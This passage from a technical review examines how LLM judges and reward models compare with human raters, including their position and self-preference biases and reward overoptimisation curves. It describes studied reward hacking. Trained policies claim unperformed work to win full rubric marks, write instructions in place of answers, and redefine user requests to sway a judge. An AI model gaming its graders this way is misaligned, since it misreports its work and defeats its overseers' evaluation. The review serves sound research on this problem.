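Comparing a judge's agreement with the majority vote to the agreement between individual raters favours the judge. If three raters and a judge each pick the better response 80% of the time, independently of each other, any two raters agree on 68% of pairs. The raters' majority is right about 90% of the time, so the judge agrees with it on 74% of pairs, despite being no more accurate than a single rater. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found higher agreement between judge and majority than between pairs of annotators,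 and warns against comparing the two directly.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares its judge with human raters more fairly. Its three authors rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from 11 models without knowing which model or training step had produced each one. They then held out one author at a time and compared that author's ratings, and the judge's, with the average of the other two authors' ratings. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.786 for the judge and 0.807 for the held-out author. The judge tended to rate responses as less harmful than people did, so the study uses its scores to track changes during training, not to measure absolute levels of harmfulness.

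Pooling the human labels can also hide disagreement among raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) groups descriptions of computer code and code changes by how much raters agreed on them. It concludes that pooled labels often make judges appear to match or surpass people on items where the raters disagree.

### The human study in the DPO paper

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to evaluate their new training method and ran a human study to justify this choice. The study compared three sets of Reddit summaries with summaries from a PPO policy at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. To cover a range of quality, the three sets came from a DPO policy, the supervised baseline, and the same PPO policy at temperature 1, where the model's choices are more random.

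The raters were volunteers, mostly Stanford students with technical backgrounds, who made 25 judgements each. Two people judged each pair in the DPO and PPO comparisons, and one person judged each pair in the baseline comparison. The researchers left out ties, which made up about 1% of the judgements.

The researchers randomised the order of the summaries and had GPT-4 judge them with two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the most important points of the post. The concise prompt added that a good summary leaves out unimportant details and is "both precise and concise". The researchers wrote the concise prompt because GPT-4 with the simple prompt preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

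| Opponent of PPO at temperature 0 | Human judgements | Opponent's wins: people | GPT-4, simple | GPT-4, concise | Agreement: simple and people | Concise and people | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 47% | 54% | 70% | 67% | 65% |
| Supervised baseline, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 27% | 32% | 77% | 79% | – |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 17% | 13% | 12% | 86% | 85% | 87% |

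GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and Rafailov and colleagues call it a reasonable proxy for human evaluation. With the simple prompt, however, GPT-4 ranked DPO below PPO, whereas people ranked it above. In that comparison, GPT-4 still agreed with people more often with the simple prompt than with the other one.

The reason is that the agreement rate counts all errors, while a win rate is distorted only by errors that don't cancel. Let $u$ be the share of judgements where the person preferred DPO and GPT-4 preferred PPO, and $v$ the share with the opposite disagreement. Then

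$$u+v = 1-\text{agreement},\qquad u-v=\text{human win rate}-\text{judge win rate}$$

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 judged wrongly in 30% of cases, and its errors favoured PPO 11 percentage points more often than DPO. It therefore wrongly favoured PPO in about 20.5% of judgements and DPO in 9.5%. With the concise prompt, the figures were 18.5% and 14.5%, so GPT-4 made more errors overall, but they were more evenly balanced.

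Changing the judge's prompt moved DPO's win rate by 7 points, the baseline's by 5 and PPO's at temperature 1 by only 1. The simple prompt contained the same question the raters answered, but it produced win rates further from theirs than the concise prompt did. The researchers therefore used the concise prompt for their main results. Because they used the same human data to choose the prompt and to validate it, the match probably looks somewhat better than it would on new data.

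The comparison with the supervised baseline matters most for checking reward training. People preferred PPO in 57% of those judgements, a net win rate of 14 points, while GPT-4 gave PPO a lead of 36 points with the concise prompt and 46 with the simple one. The human estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about −4 to 32 points. But when GPT-4 and people disagreed under the concise prompt, GPT-4 favoured PPO about 20 times and the baseline about 6 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. GPT-4 agreed with people 79% of the time and preferred the same policy overall, but it more than doubled that policy's lead.

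High agreement can also come from an easy comparison. People preferred PPO at temperature 0 to PPO at temperature 1 in 83% of judgements. A judge that always chose temperature 0 would have agreed with them 83% of the time, close to GPT-4's 85–86%.

The human study covered only summaries, although the paper also used GPT-4 to judge dialogue. In one of the paper's dialogue examples, a user asks for 7 plus 2. The reference reply is "11", while the DPO policy says nine and then describes an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose "11" as the direct and accurate answer.

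### Agreement depends on the task

In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared the judgments of PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, with human labels they collected on 50 items for each of two tasks. The model agreed with people on 77.2% of summary comparisons and 90.7% of decisions about whether a response was harmless.

Part of the difference comes from the questions, since the summary comparison had three possible outcomes, including a tie, and the harmlessness question had two. If nearly all the responses were harmless, a judge that approved everything would score well on harmlessness. With samples of this size, the margin of error is roughly 12 points for summaries and 8 for harmlessness. If each of 50 items had one label, the percentages would be multiples of 2. They aren't, so the team probably collected several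 labels for at least some items.

*Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) compared two automated judges with human raters on outputs that a reward model had helped to produce, either by training the policy or by picking the best of several responses.

| Task | PaLM 2 L with people | GPT-4 with people | Between people, from other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| English summaries | 65% | 69% | 63% |
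| Spanish summaries | 66% | 62% | 67% |
| English dialogue | 69% | 59% | 63–66% |
| Spanish dialogue | 62% | 60% | 63–66% |

Wu and colleagues take these results as support for the judges. The results are respectable for such comparisons, but the human figures come from different outputs and, in some cases, different tasks. English summaries were the only outputs on which GPT-4 matched people better than PaLM 2 L did.

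A well-defined question can raise agreement much further. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents recognise when they should not act. As a judge, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority on 97.1% of 277 responses, compared with 87.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A majority vote of these two and a third judge reached 94.6% agreement, which was lower than GPT-5.4 alone.

### Newer judges on summaries and dialogue

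Recent automated judges can match a strong human preference, even when that preference is for human writing over model writing. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), crowdworkers preferred human-written summaries to those of five models, with win rates of 66% to 90%. When the same five models served as judges, the human summaries had win rates of 70% to 95%. Both the crowdworkers and the model judges found the models' summaries polished but less informative.

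Agreement on individual criteria is less dependable. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 scored 1,600 summaries on four criteria. For fluency, both judges' agreement with experts was below zero, which is worse than expected from unrelated scores. A judge could therefore pick the better summary overall while giving useless scores for an individual quality such as fluency.

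*Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) compared six judges with 12 annotators on 37 conversations. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini reached a kappa of 0.68, slightly above the 0.65 among the annotators themselves, while the other four judges scored 0.57 to 0.60. In *CultureConverse* (2026), GPT-5 mini came closest to the human consensus among 11 judges and was within one point of it 90.1% of the time. The best of 165 three-judge panels had only a slightly lower average error than GPT-5 mini. Because these judges were the top scorers among several candidates, they would probably do a little worse on new conversations.

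An older judge can match human raters better than newer ones do. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) asked models to find problems such as misunderstandings in conversations, and the older o4-mini matched people best. GPT-5.1 found too few misunderstandings and too much repetition, and Claude Opus 4 found too many problems of most kinds. All three judges' results still correlated positively with the human raters'.

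*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on several benchmarks. Their agreement with the labels, measured by kappa, ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, where one response is verifiably better. The judges' ranking also changed between benchmarks. A judge's high score on factual questions is therefore weak evidence that it can predict preferences in dialogue.

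### Position bias

Many judges still change their verdict when the order of the responses is swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed four judges 1,200 pairs each in both orders and required them to choose one response. GPT-OSS-120b reversed its verdict on 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 53%. Choosing at random would produce reversals on 50%. The 2024 protocol would send more than half of DeepSeek's pairs to human raters.

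Judges also differ in which position they favour. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 order-dependent results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of news summaries. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of these, and the first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent results and leaned less heavily towards the second position.

Some measures of position bias miss much of it. *Reliability without Validity* measures how far a judge's rate of choosing the first response is from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points off, while the small Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points off. But a judge that always chose whichever response came first on 20% of pairs, and whichever came second on another 20%, would score zero on this measure even though its verdict depended on order for 40% of pairs.

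If researchers randomise the order of the responses, position bias makes leads look smaller. For example, if a judge follows position on half of the pairs and prefers the new policy on 70% of the rest, the new policy wins about 60% of all pairs in random order. The new policy wins 85% if it always comes second and the judge's position bias always favours the second response. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that position bias is strongest when responses are close in quality, as they often are for two checkpoints from one training run.

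### Preference for a judge's own or related output

A judge that gives its own responses high scores may be biased, or its responses may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that try to separate these explanations and stresses the need to control for quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for it by comparing how a judge and a panel of outside judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did. This held even for Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

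Judges may prefer their own outputs because the style is familiar. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed differences in style by having ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list. When the judges didn't know who had made each selection, they no longer preferred their own. When the researchers added labels to selections of equal quality, the judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, even if the labels were false. Hiding authorship is therefore worthwhile, but it can't remove a bias towards familiar wording.

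Other recent studies found little or no such bias. *Hy-MultiTurn* estimated an advantage of 0.4 points for models from the judge's own family, which could easily be chance. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) found an advantage of at most 1.2 points among three judges, which could also be chance, though it used only 200 outputs. *AgentAbstain* found no sign that GPT-5.4 favoured the newer GPT-5.5. These judges assessed performance on defined tasks, where style may affect scores less than it does when judges rank open-ended answers.

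The bias can extend to models trained on the judge's output. *Preference Leakage* (2025) trained student models on data from different language models, then used the models that had generated the data as judges. In most of the pairings tested, the judge strongly favoured the student trained on its own data. A policy trained on GPT-4's responses could therefore beat its baseline partly because its outputs resemble those of GPT-4, the judge. Swapping the order of the responses would not remove this preference, just as it would not remove a bias towards length.

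### Credit for unsupported claims of correctness

A policy can also raise its score from the judge by claiming to have done the work. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubric scores for science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. In their baseline, a small model first learned to imitate a larger model's answers, which were written to score well on the rubrics, and then trained on the rubric reward.

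One task asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The baseline's response stated that it had presented the derivation, that it was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks, but gave 0.648 to a response from the researchers' method that contained actual formulas.

Such claims became common during training. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 baseline responses (75.2%). The researchers had the flagged responses regraded, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

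| Scoring of the same 4,096 responses | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original rubric score | 0.830 |
| After regrading, before the evidence checks | 0.422 |
| After the evidence checks | 0.404 |

Qwen3-32B, the model that had given the original scores, regraded the responses, and no human rated them. Almost all of the drop in scores came from the new instructions, so the judge could detect many empty claims once the prompt warned against them. The flagged responses lost an average of 0.57 points.

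The new mean may also be inaccurate. The stricter judge may have given no credit for some real content, and responses the search didn't flag kept their original scores, which could still be inflated. The researchers' own method lost only 0.005 points, but the search had flagged just 1.7% of its responses, so this hardly tests whether the regrading was too harsh on honest answers.

The claims also weakened the reward as a training signal. In 41.2% of groups of eight responses to the same prompt, every response got full marks, so the rubric score couldn't distinguish between them. In another run, the policy learned to write instructions for an answer instead of the answer. One response about computer storage included the instruction "provide a quantitative example" and scored 30 out of 30.

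A judge's accuracy on a validation sample may not last, because training can make empty claims more common. For example, a judge might judge 85% of ordinary responses correctly but only 30% of those with empty claims. Its accuracy would be 84% on a validation sample in which 2% of responses contain empty claims, but would fall to 44% if training raised that share to 75%.

### A training reward compared with human ratings

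*CogEvol* (2026) directly compares a training reward with human ratings. Its developers train models to create slides and interactive web pages for teaching. For web pages, the reward combines two automated judges' scores with layout checks and a program that tries out the controls. The developers collected human ratings of 128 pages, apparently from one person, who didn't see the reward scores. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25.

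The gap shows that a reward of 0.54 doesn't mean a person would rate the page 0.54. It doesn't show whether the reward and the human ratings rank pages differently, because if the reward had been exactly 0.29 higher on every page, the rankings would have been identical. The actual rank correlation was 0.749. For roughly normal scores, this means the reward and the human ratings order about 78% of randomly chosen pairs of pages the same way.

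The developers attribute the gap to the rater's greater use of the low end of the scale. That is plausible, but a lenient reward would produce the same gap, and ratings from one person can't show which explanation is right. One rule in the reward was stricter than the rater. It gave zero to 18 pages that ignored user input, while the rater gave 13 of them some credit for their visible content. The developers kept this rule so that the policy couldn't earn reward with attractive pages that don't work. Without those 18 pages, the average reward would be about 0.63 and the average rating about 0.28, so the gap would be wider.

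The correlation probably overstates how well the reward guides training. The pages came from a weak small model and a strong large one, which makes many pairs easy to order. Training compares responses to the same prompt from the same policy, and the paper gives no correlation within such groups. The developers also used agreement with human ratings to choose the judges' prompts. The ratings don't follow one policy through training, so they can't show whether a given rise in reward produced better pages.

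An earlier version of this reward misled its developers because its judges saw only static images. A policy trained on it made educational games that looked good but often didn't work. Its games got worse by 9.7 points on the old score, but by 36 points when the developers rescored them with a program that operated the controls.

### Judging a trained policy against its baseline

Automated judges and human raters can still agree on whether training helped. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a reward-trained policy with its starting model, using four automated judges and human annotators. By majority vote, the judges gave the trained policy 63.3% wins and 13.3% losses, a net win rate of 50 points. The annotators gave it 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses, a net win rate of 42 points. They called more ties than the judges did, but both groups clearly preferred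 the trained policy. The annotators weren't experts, and the paper describes this small study as a diagnostic check.

In other cases, the choice of judge determines which model wins. *TIDES* (2026) compared how well fine-tuned models and the original model generate group conversations. GPT-5.4 agreed with human evaluators and preferred the original model in 66.7% to 72.5% of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 preferred one fine-tuned version by 54.2% to 45.0% and another by 62.5% to 37.5%. A developer who used only Claude would have reported that fine-tuning improved the model, even though human evaluators thought it got worse.

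The risk increases when the policy has trained against a judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a policy trained on rewards from the small model Qwen3-4B quickly earned higher scores from that model, but its scores from the larger gpt-oss-120b showed only limited improvement. Other policies in the study did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark scored by a language model, by writing adversarial responses. One tactic was to redefine the user's request to include requirements that the policy's own response met, which could lead the judge to mark down the competing response for missing them.

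## Experiments that track human preference as reward optimisation increases

Comparing a trained policy with its baseline tests the reward score at only one level of optimisation. To see how long human preference keeps rising with the score, researchers have to train policies with different amounts of optimisation and have people judge each one.

### The 2020 summarisation curve

Stiennon and colleagues measured human preference at different levels of optimisation, using summaries of Reddit posts. They used PPO to train a range of policies against one reward model, weakening the KL penalty to let some of them move further from the supervised baseline. Labellers judged each policy's summaries against the ones the Reddit posters had written, and the researchers compared these preferences with the reward model's predictions.

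Labellers judged that light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, their preference for the summaries fell below what the reward model predicted and then declined, until the model's scores were anti-correlated with their choices. Some of these policies had moved very far from the baseline, including one with a KL divergence of 250. Because the task limits summaries to fewer than 48 tokens, a typical token was more than 180 times as likely under this policy as under the baseline.

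The curve comes from an early version of the reward model. The later versions still agreed with labellers more often than chance, on 62% of comparisons between summaries from reward-trained policies. How far a developer can safely optimise therefore depends on the reward model.

Stiennon and colleagues found a similar curve with *best-of-n sampling*, which doesn't train the policy further. The model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. When they scored responses with ROUGE, which measures word overlap, labellers' preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models.

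### A reward model in place of the labellers

Gao and colleagues simulated human labellers with a "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, to avoid paying for human labels at every amount of optimisation. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.

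They measured optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy, here called $K$. For best-of-n sampling, it follows directly from the number of responses:

$$K=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

where log is the natural logarithm. Choosing from 10 responses gives a $K$ of 1.4, and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9. With $d=\sqrt{K}$, the curves that fitted the gold scores were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

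$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning respectively. $R$ is the average gold score, on a scale where the starting policy scores 0 and one unit is a standard deviation of gold scores. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain from optimisation, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data, and each method has its own pair.

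The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, that is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it is at

$$d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

where the gold score is $\beta d$. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The peak is then at a $d$ of 2.5, or a $K$ of 6.25, with a gold score of 1.25. Reaching it takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. For reinforcement learning, suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.2:

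| KL divergence $K$ | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.29 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | 1.39 |
| 225 | 15 | 0.88 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.02 |

At $K = 225$, this policy is worse than it was at $K = 4$. In the experiments, the proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$, so a developer watching only that score would have seen steady progress throughout.

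Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and the curve then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked higher. More training data generally helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

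The KL penalty made the policy stop moving earlier but did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence, so early stopping could have achieved the same effect in this experiment. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They also used the curve to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons during training. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$. In the example above, splitting the distance to the peak into two stages would raise the gold score from 1.48 to 2.50. This estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption.

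### What the simulation leaves out

Human raters sometimes contradict themselves, get tired or overlook a sentence, and the gold model's scores don't reproduce those errors. The gold model and the proxies are all GPT-3 models with an added output for the score. If they share a weakness, the gold score can keep rising where human preference would fall.

The more serious omission in Gao and colleagues' simulation is the gap between what people choose and what they want. They cite the example of a robot hand, trained on people's choices between video clips, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Without that gap, the curves show how a proxy's scores diverge from its labeller's, but they can't show at what point the labeller's own judgements stop tracking true quality.

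The same shape appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores. That curve had half the typical error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

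### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Every possible response has a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain of any policy is at most

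$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit exists because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate enough on the best responses. The second exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and they provide no information about the quality of any others. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

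Suppose that $p$ is 1%. With 10,000 comparisons, the policy reaches the second limit at a $K$ of 5.3, which caps the gain at 3.3 standard deviations. With a million comparisons, it reaches the limit at a $K$ of 9.9, which caps the gain at 4.5. A hundred times as much data raises the cap by little more than a third, and moving the policy beyond the limit adds risk with no possible benefit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold scores. The assumption of independent qualities is strong, because real reward models also learn from similar responses. The formula also gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't predict how far quality falls if a developer optimises past that limit.

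### AlpacaFarm: people and simulated annotators

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the human curve with simulated ones. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 examples and collected preferences on its responses to another 10,000 instructions. They then optimised with PPO, best-of-n sampling, and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the model on the winners of best-of-n sampling. They measured success by the win rate against Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 instructions.

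Each run of the experiment used one of three kinds of annotator for both training and evaluation. The first was a group of 16 crowdworkers, selected from 34 because they agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. The second was a pool of 13 simulated annotators, made from different language models and prompts, with 25% of the training labels flipped at random. The third was GPT-4 with a single prompt.

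| Annotators | Variability | Did the win rate eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| Simulated pool | 0.43 in training, 0.26 in evaluation | Yes |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 0.10 | No |

Variability here means how often one annotation differs from the majority of three others. GPT-4 alone agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker, but its results were still misleading about training. They showed no overoptimisation and made best-of-1,024 sampling look much better than PPO. When crowdworkers both provided the training labels and judged the outputs, PPO won 55% of comparisons with Davinci003, while best-of-1,024 sampling won only 51%.

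Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels degrade the reward model and so give the policy more errors to exploit. With a quarter of the labels flipped, even a pair that everyone agrees on gets the right label only 75% of the time. The decline was strongest with both the pool and the flipped labels, and it seemed to appear with flipped labels alone. But noise can't be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues found a decline with perfectly consistent labels. Their proxy reward models were much smaller than the gold model, which can also make them inaccurate.

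A further test put policies from the simulations in front of people:

| Policy | Labels for training | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Crowdworkers | 55% |
| PPO | GPT-4 with one prompt | 50% |
| Supervised baseline | None | 44% |
| PPO | Simulated pool with flipped labels | 43% |

The simulated evaluators, which were meant to imitate people, had given PPO trained in the noisy simulation a win rate of 47%, against 37% for the baseline, but people saw no improvement. This disagreement arose even though the simulation ranked training methods almost exactly as people did (a rank correlation of 0.98).

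Some of the early rise in human win rates may reflect the crowdworkers' preference for longer responses. Best-of-16 sampling increased the average response length from 278 to 570 characters, and PPO also made responses much longer.

### Ensembles of reward models

A policy that exploits one reward model's mistakes may get a lower score from another, so researchers have combined several reward models in an *ensemble*. They need an outside measure to tell whether this helps, because the policy is now optimised to raise the ensemble's own score.

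Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They tried three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose four models give one response 2 points and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give another response 2.5. The first response ranks higher by average, 3 to 2.5, but the second ranks higher by lowest score, 2.5 to 2. The second also ranks higher with a penalty of half the variance, which lowers the first response's score to 1 and leaves the second's at 2.5.

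The outside measure was a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on AlpacaFarm's human preferences. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, even with 25% of the labels flipped. The plain average did overoptimise with flipped labels. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score. The AdvPO simulation used a similar design to test AdvPO's own cautious method.

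Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with reward models trained on real human comparisons of Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and made five reward models from each for each task, giving 25 per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time.

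Ensembles of reward models whose members had different pretraining were the most robust. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated outputs with a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons. For the largest models on summaries, its scores showed best-of-n sampling beating the supervised baseline 90% of the time with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, 87.3% with one whose members shared pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model. They also used PaLM 2 L as an evaluator, which was not trained on the comparisons. Its judgements also favoured the ensembles, but showed more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's scores did. An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward model can make the same mistakes, and so overstate the gain.

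Some patterns persisted with every ensemble. Lists made up about 8% of the dialogue responses in the preference data, but roughly 50% of responses after training. Summaries doubled in length and contained twice as much text copied from the post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer possible errors.

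All the ensemble members rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement between them to flag the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that larger ensembles average out independent errors, but that if the members share a bias, the policy converges on what the biased average scores highly.

Together, the two ensemble studies show that ensembles delay the point at which a reward score and another automated measure diverge. No human raters judged the policies in either study, so we don't know whether people would have disliked the lists. Some might well have preferred them, because raters often favour length and formatting.

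### Nine reward models and 12,190 public votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested reward models using human judgements of the policies trained with them. They kept the training procedure fixed and changed only the reward model. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all the responses. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the preferred response, and another became the rejected one. DPO training on these pairs produced nine policies, one for each reward model.

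The researchers then put the policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three unmodified Llama models. Visitors asked questions, saw responses from two models, and voted before learning the models' names. The 12,190 votes average about 190 per pair of models, so the result for any one pair would have a margin of error of 7 percentage points if judged on those votes alone. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes gives a more precise ranking.

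In the table, accuracy is how often a reward model preferred the same response as Arena voters on difficult prompts. The next column compares the reward model's ranking of 20 well-known chatbots with the voters' ranking. Both measures come from the benchmark's web page, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*.

| Reward model | Accuracy, hard prompts | Rank correlation, 20 chatbots | Arena score of the trained policy (95% interval) |
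|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| *None (starting model)* | – | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
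| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 (1163–1180) |

The best policy led the starting model by 38 points on the Arena scale, which means it would win about 55% of contests between them. Only four of the nine policies were clearly better than the starting model, and four scored slightly below it. All nine reward models were popular and did well on benchmarks, so these qualities were weak evidence that people would like the resulting policy. Size did not help either, as the policy trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters, scored lowest.

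### Which measures predicted the votes

Accuracy on individual human preferences was the best predictor of the policies' Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77 for the benchmark as a whole. The rank correlation over 20 chatbots barely predicted those scores. Skywork-Gemma-27B had the highest rank correlation but the lowest accuracy, and the policy trained with it did no better than the starting model. A reward model can learn which chatbots people generally like without being able to pick the better of two responses from the same chatbot, which training requires.

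A reward model's performance on its weakest category of prompts tended to predict the votes better than its average performance did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Among the tests that used questions with known answers, accuracy in mathematics was the most informative.

These correlations are very uncertain, though, because they come from only nine policies. The 95% interval for 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many combinations of measure and category, so the highest correlation is probably overstated. The results also depend heavily on the two Athene models. Hard-prompt accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena scores across the table's nine rows, but only 0.28 without those two models. Four of the paper's nine authors also helped develop Athene. This can't have swayed the voters, who didn't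 know which model was which, but a test with reward models from other developers would be more convincing.

Scores on RewardBench, the standard fixed benchmark for reward models at the time, correlated negatively with the votes. This may be partly because the researchers chose reward models that did well on it. The remaining differences between these similarly high scores may be mostly noise, or reflect training aimed at the benchmark. RewardBench also includes artificial pairs, such as working code beside a deliberately broken version, whereas a reward model in training has to rank similar responses with natural mistakes.

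Accuracy can also fail as a predictor because optimisation can make rare mistakes common, which is also why a judge's validation accuracy may not last. Suppose a reward model overrates any response that calls the user's question brilliant, and one in a hundred responses does. About 2% of random test pairs will include such a response, so the fault can lower accuracy by no more than 2 points. But with best-of-100 sampling, 63% of prompts will have at least one such response among their samples, and reinforcement learning can make the compliment routine.

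Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the relationship in a simulation with more comparisons. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. For each of the 90 pairs, they compared the gain from training on the proxy with the gain from training on the gold model. If training on the gold model gained 2 points and training on the proxy gained 1.5, the proxy achieved 75% of the possible gain.

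Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this result for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. For PPO, testing whether a reward model identified the very best responses was more useful, because it must score such responses late in training. Testing on different prompts from those used to evaluate the policy weakened the correlation for PPO. A developer can therefore use accuracy to discard poor reward models, but needs human comparisons of the trained policies to choose among the good ones.

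### Forecasting the human curve from repeated ratings

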